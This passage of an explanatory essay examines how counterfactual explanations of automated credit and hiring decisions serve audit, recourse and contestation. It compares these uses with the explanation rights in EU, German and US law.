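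Explanations also help people who want to game the model. Huang and Grote warn that well-off people can do this more easily, so openness may increase inequality. This is a reason to rely less on features that are easy to fake, since the well-off can probably pay someone to work out what the model rewards even without an explanation.

Giving full access to expert auditors bound by confidentiality protects trade secrets better than answering the public's questions, and auditors can run thousands of queries that no applicant would have time to run. Huang and Grote object that handing the task to institutions removes individuals' agency. An audit may also find a model acceptable overall without showing a particular applicant whether it treated her fairly. Audits can therefore supplement personal explanations, but they are a poor replacement for them.

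### Which rule for which purpose

For recourse, the evidence favours a short and openly selective list of several options, preferably given as ranges. The list should state which other features must stay the same and what interest rate each option would bring. The person should choose among the options and, if possible, try out her own. A lender that can give only one option should also tell her which features count most, so that she can look for alternatives if that option does not suit her.

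In an audit, the auditor or a standard set beforehand should decide which features to test, alone and in combination, regardless of what the recipient would find useful or agreeable. It is a poor reason to omit a counterfactual that it is distant from the original case, changes many features, or requires changes the person cannot make.

The two rules can usually operate together, but they unavoidably conflict when the same counterfactual is both evidence about the model and a way to game it. For example, the careless driver would get the standard insurance rate if she had a minivan. If the insurer tells her this, she can judge whether her refusal was justified, but she can also exploit the model. If the insurer tells only an auditor, she can do neither.

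## Contesting a decision, and what the law requires

A driver who learns that her insurer would not have refused her if she drove a minivan may want to dispute the refusal instead of buying one. Contestation, unlike recourse, concerns a past decision and presumes that it was wrong. Huang and Grote add that contestation is adversarial. A company that helps people find its errors may lose their trust or face legal claims, so the person challenging a decision often has to rely on evidence from an opponent.

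### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision maker's own standards. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so a refusal is *normatively* incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. Since the lender cannot see the future, it adopts a rule, such as lending whenever the probability of repayment is above a threshold τ. A refusal is *epistemically* incorrect if it breaks this rule. The lender does not know the true probability p(x) for people with features x, so it uses the model's estimate p̂ and the features in its file, x̃, which may contain errors:

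- Normatively correct: approve if the applicant would repay.
- Epistemically correct: approve if p(x) > τ.
- Actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ.

Suppose the threshold for approval is a 50 per cent chance of repayment, and ten applicants have identical features. If four of them would repay, refusing all ten is epistemically correct but normatively incorrect for those four. If nine would repay but the model estimates 40 per cent, refusing all ten is epistemically incorrect, though normatively correct for the one who would default.

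Freiesleben and colleagues chose this standard because most disputes never reach a court, so the applicant has to persuade the lender. A lender that takes its own aims seriously has a reason to correct a decision that defeats them. The standard does not help a student who thinks that using AI in an exam should not count as cheating, because she objects to the school's aim. It also does not cover discrimination, such as when a model predicts repayment accurately but uses race. The researchers set discrimination aside because others had already studied it at length.

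### What a counterfactual proves about a refusal

An applicant might contest a refusal with a counterfactual showing that the model would approve someone almost identical to her. Her argument would rely on a common intuition, which Freiesleben and colleagues call the continuity rule, that people with very similar features should get the same decision. The rule has exceptions, so the argument works only if the rule is correct in her case. For example, a lender may rightly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

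The researchers proved that the model must then make an epistemically incorrect decision somewhere near her. The correct decision is the same for both inputs and the model treats them differently, so it is wrong about at least one, but the proof does not show which.

Their counterexample has a single feature x between 0 and 1, and the true probability of repayment equals x. The threshold is 0.5, so the lender should approve people from about 0.5 upwards. Its model instead estimates the probability as 2x below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x from there on, so it approves only people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused. At 0.26 the estimate would be 0.52, and the lender would approve her. The two inputs are close and should get the same decision, which is refusal, since the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.26. The model's mistake is to approve people at 0.26,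 and correcting it would not get the applicant a loan.

Other explanations do no better in this example. For someone at 0.6, LIME would show that the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true probability rises. The estimates are therefore wrong, but every decision between 0.5 and 0.7 is right. An anchor would show that the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. This reveals mistakes below 0.5 but gives no reason to change the decision for someone at 0.55.

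Real data can produce equally strange counterfactuals. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records, and it refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved her for 1,382. It is hard to see why asking for more money should make her a safer borrower. The case is not typical, because the researchers let the tree grow without limit and then picked the closest counterfactual they found among all the refused applicants. The tree classified 68 per cent of people in the test data correctly, but 70 per cent of the borrowers in the records were good risks, so approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate. An applicant could make a better argument against her refusal from that comparison than from the counterfactual.

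The continuity rule is also weakest in close cases, where people are most likely to use it. Any lender with a threshold must refuse someone just below it and approve someone just above it, so a very close counterfactual may show only that the applicant narrowly missed the threshold.

Still, a counterfactual can be useful without proving that the refusal was wrong. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to start a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision. Their definition of contestability requires only the first, so the applicant must show a serious possibility of error. By that standard the loan of 1,382 marks is good evidence, because a lender should want a person to look at the case. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify a reversal, so they judge counterfactuals more harshly. The two papers disagree mostly about how much an explanation has to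 achieve, rather than about what it shows.

### Evidence that could reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of stronger evidence. One is conflicting predictions from equally good models. Some of the choices developers make in training a model reflect what they know about lending, while others are arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that starts the computer's random draws. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different predictions for particular people, which is known as predictive multiplicity.

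Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, of which 30 would approve a refused applicant and 70 would refuse her. If the epistemically correct decision is approval, 70 of the models are wrong about her, and if it is refusal, 30 are wrong. In general, whichever decision is correct, the number of wrong models is at least the size of the smaller group.

The split shows that she would have got the loan if the lender had happened to use one of 30 other models that it had no reason to think worse. It does not mean there is a 30 per cent chance that her refusal was a mistake. The lender's own model is one of the 70 that refuse her, and if refusal is correct, all 70 are right about her. The split is a strong argument for having a person decide the case, though not for approving her automatically.

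The lender must draw the models at random, without regard to the applicant's features, or it could choose ones that agree with each other. It also needs a fair number of them, because a small sample tends to make her case look more settled than it is. If the training process produces a model that approves her 30 per cent of the time, two models will disagree in 42 per cent of draws, and the share of models in the minority will average 21 per cent instead of 30.

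If the models split because they all put her close to the threshold, say between 48 and 51 per cent, she is a borderline applicant. If they range from 20 to 80 per cent, that suggests the data contain little about people like her. The second case seems the better ground for a challenge, because more information about her could change the answer a great deal.

A decision based on wrong data is simpler to contest. A lender may have an out-of-date employment status for the applicant, or may have put a court judgment against someone with the same name on her record. If she can prove the true values and the model would approve her with them, the refusal was mistaken. This argument assumes that the model is right, but the lender can hardly dispute that while relying on it.

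To find out whether an error affected the decision, the applicant needs what Freiesleben and colleagues call *what-if access*, the ability to enter a limited number of alternative inputs she chooses and see the model's output for each. She can then remove the stranger's court judgment and check whether the decision changes. Each query gives her a counterfactual she has chosen herself and, unlike with the nearest counterfactual, she has independent proof that it describes her real situation.

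The remaining kind is *overruling evidence*, facts the model never considers. A student accused of cheating can show her professor dated drafts and handwritten notes. The accusation may have been reasonable given her answers alone, but not after the professor has seen the drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that people should base beliefs on all the available evidence, and offer a proof that an optimal model with more features makes no more normatively incorrect decisions on average than one with fewer.

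The proof gives every error equal weight, which is right only for a threshold of 50 per cent. Suppose a lender requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment and approves 100 people, of whom 85 repay, so it makes 15 errors. New evidence divides them into 50 who would all repay and 50 of whom only 35 would. The lender now refuses the second group and makes 35 errors, all of them refusals of people who would have repaid. But an 80 per cent threshold implies that one default is as bad as four such refusals, so the lender's loss, measured in mistaken refusals, falls from 60 to 35. The principle still holds for the quality of decisions by the lender's standard, but it does not guarantee fewer mistaken refusals.

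Overruling evidence is also difficult to use. The lender has no model that accepts a folder of drafts or a letter from a new employer, so the applicant must argue that the new fact raises her chance of repaying enough to justify the loan, and the two sides have to negotiate. Sometimes the applicant has no evidence to offer. If she will repay only because she later wins the lottery, the refusal is normatively incorrect, but nobody could have known that when it was made.

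### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote start from the grounds people have for a challenge. One of their cases is Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder. He was rejected for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests, which led to a discrimination lawsuit. His challenge depends on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview with a better test score. He has no case if that is false, but even if it is true, he must still show that his illness lowered his score and did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to prove the second point. Another candidate with the same score and the same counterfactual might have no such reports, so an explanation that supports one person's challenge may be useless to another.

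Challenges of this kind mostly concern features that a good recourse method filters out, such as race or disability, so Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both challenges and recourse. They also argue that a counterfactual need not be the nearest one to support a challenge. A company might tell a candidate, Kenji, that he would have got the job with one more year of experience. If he would also have got it had he been white, he may rely on that second counterfactual, however distant it is under a given distance measure.

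In another case, a hospital's model predicts that a man named Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. The pattern is generally reasonable, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which part of the model's reasoning to dispute, but it does not prove the prediction wrong. His diagnosis is the evidence for overruling it. This may be the most valuable use of a counterfactual in a challenge, although it works only for someone who knows enough about iron and thalassaemia to see the connection.

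Counterfactuals are an indirect way to find errors in a record. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She would notice the mistake if the bank told her that it would have approved a debt-to-income ratio below some figure and she knew that hers was already lower. But the bank might instead give her a counterfactual about her savings, which would not reveal the mistake. Showing her the file and asking whether it is correct would be easier and more reliable. This is a good reply to Wachter and colleagues' argument that the nearest counterfactual points to the most likely errors, at least when the file is short enough to read. After she corrects the file, the bank can run the application again.

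The limited set of questions that Huang and Grote would allow each person is more useful for the other grounds. Behm could ask about the personality test and then about his race, without first being told that a doctorate would have got him the job, which is true but useless to him. However, he might not think to ask about the test, since he may not realise that it is connected to his illness. They therefore suggest a case worker, like those who help people apply for public assistance. Someone who has seen earlier challenges to the same model would know which questions had succeeded, and could ask Behm about his health and work record before using any of his queries.

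Huang and Grote leave open how much of a burden a right to explanation should be allowed to impose. But their proposal shows that counterfactuals are easy to provide only when nobody has to use them to contest a decision successfully.

### European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The main exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception is a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

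Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and, for these automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

Credit bureaus could long avoid both articles by arguing that they only calculated the score and the bank made the decision. The bank, meanwhile, could not explain a score that it had not calculated. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau (C-634/21). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank or shop that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

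In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice considered what the bureau must then explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked about it, the bureau sent her a score that suggested very good credit and told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the answer.

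The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation, which settled a dispute that began before Wachter and colleagues wrote. The right is mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision under Article 22. Neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how.

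The Court then comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. It said a national court could find it sufficient to tell the customer "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. The Court did not require this or specify which variation to use, so a company could choose a convenient one, as the previous section described. But since the explanation is meant to help the customer challenge the decision, a variation that hides the grounds for a challenge would seem to fall short of the purpose the Court gave.

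The Court treated errors in the data separately. People check for them by obtaining a copy of the data under the general part of Article 15, not through the explanation. This agrees with Huang and Grote's advice to show Aisha her file.

The Court held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Data protection authorities can also demand all the information they need for their own investigations, under Article 58. Of these rules, only this one allows a real audit, because the authority can ask about the model and not just about one person.

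Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already entitles people to all three of their kinds of evidence. The argument is strong for wrong data, which Article 15 covers, and fairly strong for overruling facts, since the right to express a point of view would mean little if nobody had to consider what the person said. It is weakest for predictive multiplicity, where they rely on a recital (a passage explaining the law's purpose) under which companies should minimise the risk of errors. That wording hardly implies a duty to report how 100 other models would have decided. Article 22 also does not state when a company must reverse a contested decision, so a person can have a right to a review without any standard for when the challenge should succeed.

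### The German SCHUFA judgments

German courts had to apply these principles to a bureau that had long kept its weights secret. LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, noted that a 2014 Federal Court of Justice ruling had treated the algorithm and the weighting of the data as trade secrets. Claimants also had trouble proving that a score had determined a decision. OLG Nürnberg (2025), an appeal court, placed the whole burden of proof on the person concerned, reasoning that the bureau knew no more than she did about how its customers reach their decisions.

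On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice decided four cases (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25) brought by people who wanted SCHUFA to explain their credit scores. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to the appeal court in Dresden. But *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the written reasons are much less favourable to the bureau than the outcome. When a score was decisive in whether a bank or shop accepted a customer, the bureau must explain how it rated each type of data and how much weight each rating carried, and it cannot refuse simply by calling its method a secret. The judges also named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

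The claimants must still show that each score was decisive, and the court in Dresden now has to examine this. The judges also doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", a general figure that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves and the one people are most likely to know.

An explanation of weights also differs from the variation that the Court of Justice described. SCHUFA groups its data into types such as past defaults, recent credit applications, length of credit history and general details, which include date of birth and gender. A claimant who learns that the length of her credit history counted heavily against her still does not know whether a longer one would have changed the bank's answer. But she learns something about every type of data, including gender, whereas a bureau could choose a variation that leaves gender out. The German remedy may therefore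 be more useful to someone who suspects discrimination.

### Consumer credit and the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if no person plays a meaningful part in the decision. Article 18 of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) is broader, because it covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. She can also express her point of view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her, it must tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result. Lenders may not use sensitive data, such as health records, or information from social networks, so she knows which specific features to ask about.

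These rules have applied since 20 November 2026, but they reach consumers through national laws, which were due a year earlier. Germany missed that deadline; the committee report on its bill, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), dates from April 2026.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment, to make decisions with serious adverse effects. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article gives no right to a review. It applies only where other EU law does not already grant a right to such an explanation, so it will probably matter less for loans than for hiring, where a manager often makes the final choice and Article 22 of the GDPR does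 not apply.

It is now less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The original date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a rejected applicant can argue that the right already applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and a company has an obvious defence until the rules on those systems apply. An applicant can therefore rely on the right safely only from December 2027.

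### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required American lenders that refuse credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. A statement that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several methods of choosing the reasons. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the passing mark. Suppose that in the loan case those people average $85,000 in salary and $28,000 in the bank. The applicant, with $75,000 and $25,000, is 10,000 points behind them on salary and 5 × 3,000 = 15,000 points behind on her balance, so the notice would list her bank balance first and her salary second. The lender would not have to tell her that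 $30,000 in the bank would have been enough. Under the commentary, the lender need not explain whether a factor was too high or too low. The commentary also states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant.

Such a notice gives her a rough idea of what to improve and some material for a challenge, but no counterfactual. The lack of one is not always a disadvantage. In the experiment with career counsellors, people who had a ranked list of reasons found faster routes than people who had a single counterfactual. The list is less useful to someone who suspects that one particular feature reversed the decision.

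In 2022 and 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. Under the circulars, a lender could not excuse a vague notice by saying its model was too opaque to explain, and it could not pick a reason from the standard form if the real reason was something else. The Bureau withdrew this enforcement guidance in May 2025, but the statute and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons.

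Another statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers errors in the data. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any mistakes, which the bureau must normally investigate within 30 days. This is close to what Huang and Grote recommend for Aisha, except that under the Act she would see the file only after the refusal.

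Neither statute gives her a general right to have a person reconsider the decision. Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaces the state's 2024 AI law and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, goes further. It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, such as those about loans, jobs and housing. After an adverse outcome, people can learn what part the system played, correct inaccurate personal data and ask for human review.

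### What each rule secures

| Rule | Audit | Recourse | Contestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | One person's data and the logic applied to them | Only if the explanation happens to include a change she can make | Supplies the evidence |
| GDPR, Article 22 | None | None | Human intervention and a right to contest, for fully automated decisions |
| GDPR, Article 58 | Access for supervisory authorities | None | Indirect, if an authority takes up a complaint |
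| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | None beyond the explanation | Same as Article 15 | Explanation and review, even if a person took part |
| AI Act, Article 86 | None beyond the explanation | Same as Article 15 | Explanation without review |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | None | Main reasons, without the values needed | Reasons without review |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | One person's credit file | Key factors behind a credit score | Correction of wrong data |
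| Colorado SB 26-189 | None for the public | None | Correction and human review |

The law gives applicants the most help in contesting a decision, mainly when the data are wrong, which is where counterfactuals are least necessary. None of these rules requires a lender to work out which actions would get an applicant a loan, to check that those actions would make her more likely to repay, or to honour its advice after refitting its model. A lender can comply with all the rules by telling the 28-year-old engineer or the 65-year-old borrower why it refused the loan. A guarantee like the one Wachter and colleagues proposed would have to come from the lender's own contract or from new legislation.
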